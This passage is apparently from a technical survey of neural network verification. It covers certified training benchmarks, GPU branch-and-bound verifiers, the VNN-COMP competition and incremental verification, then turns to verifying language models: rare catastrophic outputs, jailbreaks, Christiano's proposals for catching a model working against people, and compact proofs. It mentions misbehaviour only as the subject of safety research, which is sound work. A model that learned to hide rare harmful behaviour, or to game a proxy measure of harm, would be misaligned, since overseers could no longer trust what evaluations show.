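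An exact signal may also be highly sensitive. In the one-dimensional controller example, the worst state for k above 2.5 is x = 1/k, where the motor reaches its limit, and the violation there is 1 − 2.5/k. Even this simple case contains a ratio, because the position of the kink depends on the weight. Larger networks have many such kinks, so the exact loss could also be a complicated function with many local optima. Nobody has measured how complicated it is for an image classifier.

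An exact verifier can verify every image that any relaxation can, so with perfect training, an exact signal would produce weights at least as good as IBP's. But hBox has the same theoretical advantage over IBP and did worse in practice. Dai and colleagues' drone example shows that gradient descent can work with an exact signal, though only for three networks with 80 neurons in total.

For image classifiers, a more serious difficulty may be that an exact signal does nothing to make the network easier to verify. Adversarial training suggests what would happen, because attacks often come close to the true worst case. De Palma's attack-trained network was accurate and withstood most attacks, yet the verifier could prove almost nothing about it in 600 seconds per image. If exact training produced similar networks, its own queries would become slower as training went on. The looseness of IBP helps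 here, because a network can only achieve a low IBP loss if its intervals stay narrow, and narrow intervals also make exact verification faster. An exact signal would probably need an additional term to make the network easier to verify, such as an IBP loss or a penalty on unstable ReLUs.

Smoothing might help with kinks and local optima. Balauca and colleagues point out that PGPE could use bounds from branch and bound, because it does not need a gradient. It could use an exact solver for the same reason. They tested the idea only with a slightly tighter version of CROWN, on a very small MNIST network, where certified accuracy rose from 85.00 to 85.15 per cent. With 256 sampled sets of weights and one second per exact query, one pass over the CIFAR-10 training images would take 148 days.

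### Accuracy and computing time in 2026

In February 2026, De Palma added distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher trains only against attacks, so it is accurate but hard to verify. The student trains with CC-IBP and an extra penalty that keeps the values in its last hidden layer close to the teacher's. In June, Kaulen and colleagues re-evaluated older methods by searching automatically over their settings, with 300 training runs per method and benchmark. They verified the best networks with alpha-beta-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

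Both papers used a seven-layer convolutional network, which has about 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and larger images. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP (De Palma) | 79.8% / 63.5% | 54.1% / 34.9% | 41.3% / 26.5% |
| CC-IBP with distillation (De Palma) | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
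| MTL-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| SABR (Kaulen and colleagues) | 82.0% / 64.1% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| IBP alone (Kaulen and colleagues) | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, better settings improved SABR about as much as distillation improved CC-IBP. At 8/255, no method has a clear advantage in certified accuracy, and plain IBP does as well as its successors. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress on larger perturbations has stalled.

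All these figures somewhat overestimate performance on new images, because both papers report results on the same images used to choose the settings, which is common practice in the field. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose the settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method did worse.

Verification usually takes longer than training. De Palma measured training times on one graphics processor and estimated verification times from the first 500 test images. These are the times with distillation, including training the teacher:

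| Benchmark | Training | Verifying the test set | Verification per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.1 hours | 30 hours | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.2 hours | 3.0 hours | 1.1 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 25 hours | 77 hours | 28 s |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 120 hours | 336 hours | 24 s |

The CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 trained for 160 epochs of about 100 seconds each. One exact pass over the 50,000 training images would take 6.3 days at 11 seconds per image, about 5,500 times as long as an epoch of ordinary certified training. Exact checks in all 160 epochs would take 2.8 years. This estimate is optimistic for the same reasons as with the digit classifiers.

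A small share of the queries accounts for most of the time. With the 1,000-second limit, Kaulen and colleagues needed an average of 47 seconds per image to verify MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, or 1,311 hours for ten networks. With a 100-second limit, the average fell to 7.5 seconds and the total to 208 hours. At most 7.5 per cent of queries can have reached the shorter limit, and those queries took at least 84 per cent of the original time. The shorter limit lowered certified accuracy slightly but barely changed which networks came out best. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend developing training methods that make verification quick, rather than using ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust. A training loop could also stop hard queries early and use a bound for those images, but its signal would then not be exact.

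### Networks with a built-in certificate

Another approach limits how fast the network's outputs can change, so that computing a certificate takes about one forward pass. A network is 1-Lipschitz if no output changes by more than the input does. For image classifiers, researchers usually measure the change in the input by the pixel that changes most.

Suppose each pixel can change by at most ε. The correct label's score can then fall by at most ε, and any wrong label's score can rise by at most ε, so the margin between them shrinks by at most 2ε. The label is therefore certain to stay the same if

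score of the correct label − highest score of a wrong label > 2ε

For ε = 8/255, the margin must exceed 0.063. The check needs only the scores for the original image. Training can increase the margin directly because it is an ordinary network output.

The architecture has to make the network 1-Lipschitz for every choice of weights. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to at most 1. ReLU is also 1-Lipschitz, and so is any chain of 1-Lipschitz layers. Ordinary layers with this restriction tend to lose too much information, so researchers have designed other kinds of neurons. SortNet, for example, sorts the absolute values of a neuron's shifted inputs before taking a weighted sum.

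The certificate is sound, because a margin above 2ε rules out a change of label, but it is not exact, because a smaller margin does not imply a violation. Suppose the only input is x and the two scores are x and −x. At x = 0.1 the margin is 0.2, so the certificate covers changes of less than 0.1. This is exactly right, since the label changes at x = 0. If the scores are instead x/2 and 0, the label still changes at x = 0, but the margin at x = 0.1 is only 0.05, so the certificate covers changes of less than 0.025, a quarter of the true distance. If the scores are x and x − 0.1, they rise and fall together, so the label never changes, yet the certificate covers only changes of less than 0.05. The condition assumes that both scores move as fast as possible in opposite directions, whereas an exact verifier would compute how they actually move.

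De Palma compares SortNet, the strongest of these designs, with the distilled ReLU networks. The figures for the ReLU networks come from a single training run, so they differ slightly from the averages above:

| Benchmark | SortNet: standard / certified | Distilled ReLU network: standard / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.7% / 56.9% | 81.6% / 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.8% / 40.4% | 55.1% / 35.5% |
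| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.7% / 18.2% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 14.8% / 9.5% | 28.2% / 14.0% |

SortNet, from 2022, still has the higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and De Palma notes that training on additional generated images can raise it further. He suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations for changes of this size. For smaller changes, ReLU networks are clearly better on both measures, although certifying each image takes seconds of branch and bound.

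## Graphics processors, reused proofs and the speed-up still needed

An exact training signal for image classifiers would need queries that take milliseconds, but branch and bound still takes seconds. The largest speed-up so far came around 2021, when verifiers moved from ordinary processors to graphics processors (GPUs). Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, illustrates how that worked and what still takes time.

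### How a split enters the bound

Alpha-beta-CROWN computes a bound by working backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. It replaces each ReLU in that layer with a straight line above or below it, which turns the output bound into a weighted sum of the previous layer. Repeating this for every layer leaves one linear function of the input, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute. The line above an unstable ReLU is the sloping line of the triangle relaxation. The line below it can have any slope between 0 and 1, and the verifier adjusts these slopes (the "alpha" in its name) with gradient steps to tighten the bound.

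Splitting on a neuron adds a condition to each case, such as p ≥ q. A linear program can include the condition directly, but plain bound propagation leaves it out. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added these conditions to bound propagation using a multiplier for each split, the "beta" in the name.

Suppose the output is ReLU(p − q) − 2(p − q), with p and q between 0 and 1. In the case p ≥ q, the ReLU passes its input through, so the output is −(p − q), which is never above 0. But the inputs in this case form a triangle, half of the square, which no box can match exactly. If the verifier maximises −(p − q) over the whole square, it gets 1, at p = 0 and q = 1, which is outside this case.

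The remedy is to add β·(p − q), where β is zero or positive. In this case p − q is never negative, so the new term can only raise the expression, and its maximum over the whole square is still a valid upper bound:

−(p − q) + β·(p − q) = (β − 1)·(p − q)

The maximum over the square is the distance between β and 1, so it is 1 for β = 0, 0.5 for β = 0.5, and 0 for β = 1. The verifier finds a good β by gradient steps and can stop at any time, because every non-negative β gives a valid bound.

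Wang and colleagues prove that with the best slopes and multipliers, this bound equals the optimum of the linear program, provided the bounds on the hidden neurons stay fixed. Their method can tighten those hidden bounds at the same time, so it sometimes gives a tighter bound than the linear program.

The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect impossible cases. Suppose a later split requires p − q ≤ −0.5, which contradicts p ≥ q. If both conditions get the same multiplier β, the terms in p − q cancel and the bound drops by 0.5β. The bound falls without limit as β grows, so the verifier can discard the case. Without the multipliers, a verifier based on bound propagation still needed a slow linear-programming solver to find such contradictions.

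### From linear programs to batches

All the subproblems in a query share the same network and differ only in which neurons are fixed and in their slopes and multipliers. A GPU can therefore bound thousands of them at once with the same matrix multiplications, much as it processes a batch of images in training. Standard linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel this way.

Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 queries per network and a limit of one hour per query. Each cell gives the average time and the share of queries that ran out of time:

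| Verifier | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound with linear programs | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2,850 s (68%) | 2,418 s (46%) | 2,302 s (40%) |
| GPU bounds without multipliers | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| Beta-CROWN | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

Beta-CROWN was 20 times as fast as the method in the first row on the base network and about 480 times as fast on the deep one. The true speed-up is probably larger, because the one-hour limit cuts short the older verifiers' slowest queries. However, most of the older timings come from other papers, so hardware differences may explain part of the measured speed-up.

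The time per subproblem fell much more than the total time. On the base network, the linear-programming verifier needed about 2.3 seconds per subproblem and Beta-CROWN about 0.6 milliseconds, a 4,000-fold difference. But Beta-CROWN examined 208,000 subproblems per query, compared with 1,020 for the older verifier, partly because it continued on hard queries that the older one could not finish.

A GPU reaches such speeds only when it has enough subproblems to process at once. On the deep network, Beta-CROWN needed just 41 subproblems per query, and each took about 140 milliseconds. A training loop could give the GPU enough work by batching subproblems from many images.

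### What the verification competition measures

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in 2026. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries, or 94 per cent, followed by Vibecheck with 92 per cent and PyRAT with 79 per cent. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so AI may also shorten the work of building faster verifiers.

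These are some of alpha-beta-CROWN's results in 2026:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Average time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
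| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network was among the easiest, though some of its queries allowed only one pixel to change. The small transformers were much harder, partly because they contain nonlinear operations besides ReLU. The share of queries settled also depends on how the queries were chosen. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks excluded images that simple bounds could already verify. Four tools settled all 100 queries in another benchmark, which encodes 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks, so even networks built to be hard can be manageable at that size.

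Time limits in the main track averaged 141 seconds per query. The organisers subtract each tool's start-up time and give no bonus for speed, so an answer after five milliseconds earns the same ten points as one after 115 seconds. This scoring is reasonable for checks after training but gives developers little reason to make easy queries faster. On many of the ACAS Xu queries, alpha-beta-CROWN took about two seconds even after start-up time was subtracted.

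Many queries do not need branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack, then computes linear bounds, and returns no answer if neither works. It settled 1,551 queries, or 46 per cent, although it also gave 14 wrong answers. A training loop would benefit greatly from a version of this method that runs in milliseconds on a batch of images.

No benchmark in the 2026 competition scores millisecond queries or sequences of slightly changed networks. The closest benchmark is a set of safety certificates for control systems, which includes a network before and after fine-tuning for each task, but the competition treats the two as unrelated queries. The organisers list a batch-processing mode as a future idea. A benchmark for training might supply 1,000 successive versions of one network and score the total time to verify them all.

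### Carrying the search tree to the next network

A verifier for such a sequence could reuse much of its work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes one called IVAN. Branch and bound produces a tree whose root is the original query. Each split adds two branches, and the leaves are the cases the verifier finally proved. When the weights change, the leaves still cover every allowed input. IVAN can therefore start from the leaves, recompute their bounds for the new weights, and split only those that no longer pass.

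Starting from the old leaves saves at most about half of the bounds by itself, because a tree with 100 leaves has 99 internal nodes, and IVAN skips those but still has to bound all 100 leaves. To save more, IVAN also prunes the tree. It measures how much each split improved the bound on the old network, removes splits that achieved little, and prefers the useful ones when it has to split again. In a small example from the paper, verifying the updated network takes nine bounds from scratch, five from the old leaves, and three from the pruned tree.

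On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu networks. Its largest speed-up was 43-fold, from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, on an MNIST query where pruning had reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28. The gains were largest on slow queries, and easy ones became slightly slower because storing the tree takes time.

The updates in these tests rounded the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, as engineers do to shrink a finished network. Ugare and colleagues also tried random changes to every weight. With changes of 2 per cent, IVAN was 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as verifying from scratch. With changes of 10 per cent, it was slower on four of the five networks, because the old tree no longer suited the new weights.

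IVAN was not tested on successive gradient steps. One step changes the weights very little, which should suit IVAN, but training an image classifier does not use the same image at every step. With 50,000 images and 250 per step, 200 updates pass before training returns to an image, and by then its tree may be out of date. Storing the trees would also take a lot of space, since at 200,000 subproblems per image, the trees for the whole training set would have about 10 billion nodes. Over thousands of updates, each tree would collect splits that are no longer useful, so IVAN would have to keep pruning them. A controller with a single specification avoids most of these problems, because there is only one tree to store and the specification can be checked as often as needed.

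Ugare and colleagues prove that an existing proof stays valid, without any new bounds, if only the last layer changes and the change is small enough. Suppose the specification concerns one output, the weakest leaf passes with a margin of 0.1, and the vector of values entering the last layer never has a length above 10. The proof then holds for any change to the last layer's weights of total size up to 0.1/10 = 0.01. If each training step changed those weights by 0.0001, the proof would last for at least 100 steps. The theorem does not cover real training, which changes every layer.

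Reuse seems harder with mixed-integer programming. Ugare and colleagues gave the solver Gurobi its earlier solution as a starting point and found no significant speed-up. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), the verifier records each combination of neuron signs it finds to be impossible, called a conflict, and skips it in later, narrower queries about the same network. Conflicts still hold in narrower queries because these allow fewer inputs. A weight update may invalidate them, so a training loop would have to check them again.

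### Smaller networks and better search orders

A verifier can also simplify the network before it starts to branch. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, do this by removing stable neurons. They delete the ReLUs that are always off for the allowed inputs and merge those that are always on into at most as many neurons as the next layer has. The smaller network gives exactly the same outputs for those inputs.

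Removing stable neurons cut the number of ReLUs by a factor of 10.6 on average but made alpha-beta-CROWN only about 1.5 times as fast, because it makes each bound quicker to compute without reducing the number of cases to check. In training, the verifier would also have to repeat the reduction for every image and after every weight update.

Changing the order of the search can help more when the network violates the specification. Basic branch and bound handles subproblems in the order it creates them. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) instead start with those most likely to contain a counterexample. They estimate this likelihood from how many splits led to the subproblem and how far its bound is from proving the specification. One version always takes the most promising subproblem, and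 another sometimes picks a less promising one to avoid getting stuck.

The method was up to 25 times as fast as existing verifiers on MNIST and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10, mainly on queries with a counterexample. If the specification holds, the verifier has to finish every branch, whatever order it takes them in. Finding counterexamples faster suits counterexample-guided training, but it helps less with computing the exact worst-case loss, because even after finding the worst input the verifier must show that no other input is worse.

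### Linear programming, new chips and quantum search

Some linear-programming solvers now run on GPUs. They replace the usual sequence of dependent steps with many simple updates, mostly matrix multiplications. Alpha-beta-CROWN already does something similar when it adjusts its slopes and multipliers, with the advantage that every intermediate result is a valid bound, so a general GPU solver would probably add little.

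On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm depends on the number of variables and constraints but not on how many digits the numbers have. This improves the theoretical guarantee for each bounding step that solves a linear program and for checking a single on-off pattern of ReLUs, but it does not change the number of branches. Removing the dependence on digits also helps verification little, since network weights usually have at most 32 bits.

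Specialised chips can compute each bound faster, and Wang and colleagues note that the basic method already runs on Google's TPUs as well as on GPUs. A chip ten times as fast makes a query up to ten times as fast, but if the search doubles with each unstable neuron, it can handle only three or four more of them in the same time. AI chips also get much of their speed from low-precision arithmetic, which is risky in a proof.

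A quantum computer could in principle search N cases in about √N steps, and no quantum algorithm can do better when the cases have no structure to exploit. A search over 60 unstable neurons would then take about as many steps as an ordinary search over 30. That is a large gain, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

Each quantum step would also be very slow. On the CIFAR-10 base network, 208,000 subproblems would become about 456 steps. If one bound takes a million multiplications of 16-bit numbers, each multiplication takes 256 elementary operations, and the machine performs a million reliable operations per second, one after another, then one step takes 256 seconds. The whole search takes 32 hours, compared with 118 seconds for Beta-CROWN. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that quantum search would help first on enormous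 searches, which would take too long for a training loop anyway.

### Rounding error

Another weakness of fast verifiers is that they compute with rounded numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format keeps only about seven digits. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The result can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which varies between programs and chips.

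Rounding can make a proof invalid, because a rounded bound may fall just on the safe side of the limit when the true bound is on the other side. Even a valid proof usually applies to the network in exact arithmetic, which differs slightly from the network that runs on a device.

A verifier can stay sound by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down, but this takes extra work and does not fit well with the fastest matrix routines. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only on ordinary processors. Exact arithmetic avoids rounding, but the numbers get longer. Multiplying two 24-bit numbers can give a 48-bit result, so after seven layers of 24-bit weights, a value can need 192 bits or more. GPUs have no fast hardware for numbers of that length.

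Rounding also caused trouble in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a specification while another returned an accepted counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If it satisfies the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it earns points but can't show that another tool's proof is wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

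The competition can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some errors may go unnoticed. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN. ACT may well be right, but the benchmark's creators had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

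Rounding errors matter much less for a training signal. An error of one millionth in the worst-case loss hardly changes a weight update, and one forward pass can confirm most counterexamples. The training loop can therefore use fast arithmetic. Only the final proof needs careful rounding, because a single wrong bound among billions could invalidate it.

### The gap for two image classifiers

How much faster exact verification would have to become depends on how long a training run may take. The table below is based on a limit of one day on one GPU for 200 epochs, with one exact query per image per epoch. The MNIST time is from Wang and colleagues, for a convolutional network called ConvBig. The CIFAR-10 time is De Palma's 11 seconds for a seven-layer network with pixel changes of up to 2/255.

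| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured time per query | 3.1 s | 11 s |
| Queries in 200 epochs | 12 million | 10 million |
| Total time at that speed | 430 days | 1,270 days |
| Time per query for a one-day run | 7.2 ms | 8.6 ms |
| Speed-up needed | 430 times | 1,270 times |

The MNIST gap is about as large as the 480-fold speed-up on the deep network, the best gain from the move to GPUs. Later improvements are much smaller. If IVAN's 2.4-fold gain and the 1.5-fold gain from removing stable neurons both applied in full, the CIFAR-10 gap would still be about 350-fold.

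These estimates are optimistic because, as with the digit classifiers, the times are for finding any violation, not the worst one, and because they include queries that the verifier never settled. On the MNIST network, 1.1 per cent of images remained undecided, with neither a proof nor a successful attack. Ladner and colleagues report that on a newer CIFAR-10 network trained for changes of 2/255, 6.58 per cent of images were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Nobody knows how long exact answers for undecided images would take, but the time already spent on these brings the average to at least 66 seconds per image and the gap to more than 7,600-fold. On a wider version, 14.33 per cent were undecided and the gap is at least 16,600-fold.

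Even with the roughly 1,270 GPUs that could in principle do the CIFAR-10 work in a day, which a large laboratory could afford for an experiment, the run would still take about 463 days, as worked out earlier for 1,000-second queries. About 16 of the 250 images in a typical step (6.58 per cent) would be undecided and run for the full 1,000 seconds, and the next step could not start until they finished.

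The loop could instead give each image a fixed amount of work. At 0.6 milliseconds per subproblem, the one-day budget allows about 14 subproblems per CIFAR-10 image. Branch and bound gives a valid bound whenever it stops, so that bound would work as a training signal. It would be exact for images that need very few splits. For the rest, this would be certified training with tighter bounds, which have not reliably produced better networks.

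## Language models: what stands in for exact verification

Training adjusts a language model on sampled text, so it does little about behaviour that the samples almost never trigger. If a model does something catastrophic on one prompt in a billion, a sample of a million prompts has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no example. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that such prompts can become much more common once the model is in use, especially when people search for them, as they do with "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). An exact verifier would either find such a prompt or prove that none exists, but none can handle a full-sized language model, so researchers have looked for weaker substitutes.

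### Adversarial training, transparency and verification

In February 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared three ways to stop a model from ever failing catastrophically. He was mainly concerned with a capable model working against people, rather than with ordinary mistakes.

Adversarial training searches for bad inputs, but the search can always miss some. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The tenth then takes 17 minutes and the thirtieth takes 34 years, but a model in wide use might encounter the thirtieth much sooner.

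Transparency means looking inside the model for signs of danger. Christiano argued that gradient descent makes a model capable only at what it practises in training, so any part that could do serious, deliberate harm must also be active on training data. Researchers might therefore find that part by examining the model as it processes training data, without having to guess the input that triggers the harm.

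Verification is difficult because it takes a lot of computation and there is no specification to verify against. Christiano thought the computation might be manageable if engineers trained the model to be easy to verify and required only a property that it satisfies by a comfortable margin. Certified training of image classifiers works on the same principle.

Christiano also described relaxations as a way to shorten proofs by giving the attacker more freedom. A brute-force proof is exponentially long because it shows separately that each input is safe. The triangle relaxation instead lets the attacker set each ReLU's output anywhere inside the triangle, even if no real input produces those values. If this attacker still can't cause a violation, the network is safe, and checking this takes only a linear program.

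### Why transformers are harder to verify

Language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Their main component is attention, which lets each position in the text use information from other positions. Attention gives every position a score, converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

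Attention is hard to verify. Suppose two scores each lie between −1 and 1, and both positions hold the value 1. The output is exactly 1 whatever the scores are, because the attention weights sum to 1. But each weight can be as high as 0.88, and interval arithmetic treats the two weights as independent, so it gives an upper bound of 1.76. As with the drones, splitting on neurons does not make the problem linear, because exponentials and products of variables remain.

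Prompts are also discrete. The models Wu and Hilton studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 7 × 10⁴⁶ prompts of ten tokens. A verifier can enclose the tokens' numerical representations in a box, but many points in the box match no token, so a counterexample may not correspond to any actual prompt.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, determined how hard exact verification is for transformers. They asked whether a given transformer accepts at least one input, which is the same as asking whether a counterexample exists. They studied encoders, which are simpler than the full encoder-decoder transformer, so their lower bounds also apply to the full transformer.

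| Limits on the transformer | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Inputs of any length, unlimited precision | Undecidable |
| Inputs of any length, precision that grows slowly with length | Undecidable |
| Inputs of at most n tokens, counting n itself as the problem's size | NP-complete |
| Inputs of at most n tokens, counting only the digits of n | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Inputs of any length, numbers with a fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

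"Undecidable" means that no program can answer the question correctly for every transformer, however long it runs. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the certificates can be exponentially long. NEXPTIME-hardness is a stronger result than the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks, because it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming that P and NP differ.

The undecidability results don't apply directly to real models. These have a maximum prompt length and use numbers with a fixed number of bits, so a program could in principle try every prompt. The results also concern the worst case, and Sälzer and colleagues note that their theorems don't rule out incomplete verifiers. All the earlier transformer verifiers they cite are incomplete.

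Exact verification is still difficult for tiny transformers, such as the vision transformers in the 2026 competition, which have at most 76,000 parameters. Wu and Hilton used very small language models, but the matrix that produces the output scores in these models alone has 24.7 million parameters.

### No formal definition of harm

Verifying a language model requires a precise specification, which faster computers would not provide. A verifier can check whether a model ever outputs a particular token, because that condition is precise. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains why "the model never gives harmful advice" is so hard to make precise. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the world, so the specification would need a detailed model of the world. The specification could instead require that the language model never give advice it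 believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

A simpler measure might stand in for harm, such as a list of forbidden phrases or the score from a second network trained on human judgements. But training against such a measure can make it stop tracking harm. A model that avoids every phrase on the list can still use other words to explain how to make a poison. An exact verifier would make this worse in one respect, because proving that the model follows the wrong rule would give people false confidence.

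Christiano suggested using a slow but trustworthy judge as the specification. The judge could take far longer than the model because it would not have to run every time someone uses the model. If the judge is a learned network, though, its mistakes become part of the specification, and the verifier has to analyse both networks together. The verifier might also have to run the judge far more often than training does. Christiano also suggested building up a trusted judge in stages, starting with a narrow range of questions.

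A more speculative idea was to replace the formal specification with a learned judge that rates both real internal states and the impossible ones a cheating attacker can reach. Christiano expected the result to have a statistical meaning rather than be an ordinary proof. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* makes the judge's task easier by requiring only that the model always behave acceptably, and leaves average performance to ordinary training. Someone still has to define "acceptable", but that is less demanding than defining everything people want.

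### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Work on compact proofs avoids the specification problem by using a task with a clear right answer, and it reduces the computation by drawing on knowledge of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

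The networks had learned to give steeply more attention to larger numbers, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much as 49, and then to copy the number with the most attention. Gross and colleagues turned this description into programs that compute a bound from the networks' weights.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof is much shorter and checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on all of these inputs that match an input with more different numbers, it must also be right on that input. The sub-cubic proofs save more work by grouping together all numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst about each group.

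| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 loses another 25 points.

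The refinement in the last two rows addresses the same kind of looseness that interval bounds have. Suppose the program needs the minimum of f + g, where both depend on a number y that is either 0 or 1. When y is 1, f is 10 and g is −10. When y is 0, both are 0. The sum is always 0, but minimising f and g separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses y = 0 for f and y = 1 for g. Gross and colleagues move the average effect of y from g into f before minimising, which gives the correct answer of 0 in this example.

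In a compact proof, a mistaken explanation of how the network works loosens the bound but can't make the proof false. Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds on networks that fitted their explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for testing such explanations, and cites two later papers that use the method.

A bound that takes 34 million operations could easily be computed at every training step. But Gross and colleagues applied their proofs only to networks with fixed weights, and they worked out their explanation by studying a finished network. A half-trained network may not yet use the same method, in which case the bound could be close to zero.

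It is also unclear how far the approach can scale. Vocabulary size alone need not prevent it, since the cubic proof for a network of this design with 48,262 tokens would take roughly 10¹⁶ operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in a few minutes. The bigger obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. This part looks like noise and has little effect in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where the errors in successive matrices combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. More layers would probably make this worse.

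Proving average accuracy is also a much weaker goal than ruling out rare catastrophes. The cubic proof allows for errors on about 790,000 inputs, although the networks make about 13,000 on average. A proof would have to establish accuracy above 99.9999999 per cent to show that failures occur on fewer than one prompt in a billion.

*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes replacing the network with code that can be proved correct. In a toy example, an automated tool extracted the algorithm from a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote it in Python. The researchers then proved the code correct for all numbers. This works when what the network has learned fits in a short program. Nobody has shown that this is true of how a language model handles open-ended conversation.

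### Estimating the probability of a rare output

At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, Wu and Hilton tried to estimate, rather than prove, how often a model produces a particular output. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random prompts, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. In each case they chose 256 target tokens and tried to estimate the probability that the model would rank each one first as the next token.

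The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on 4.3 billion prompts, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling would nearly always find no examples. The measured values are rough at the low end, since a one-in-a-billion output appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

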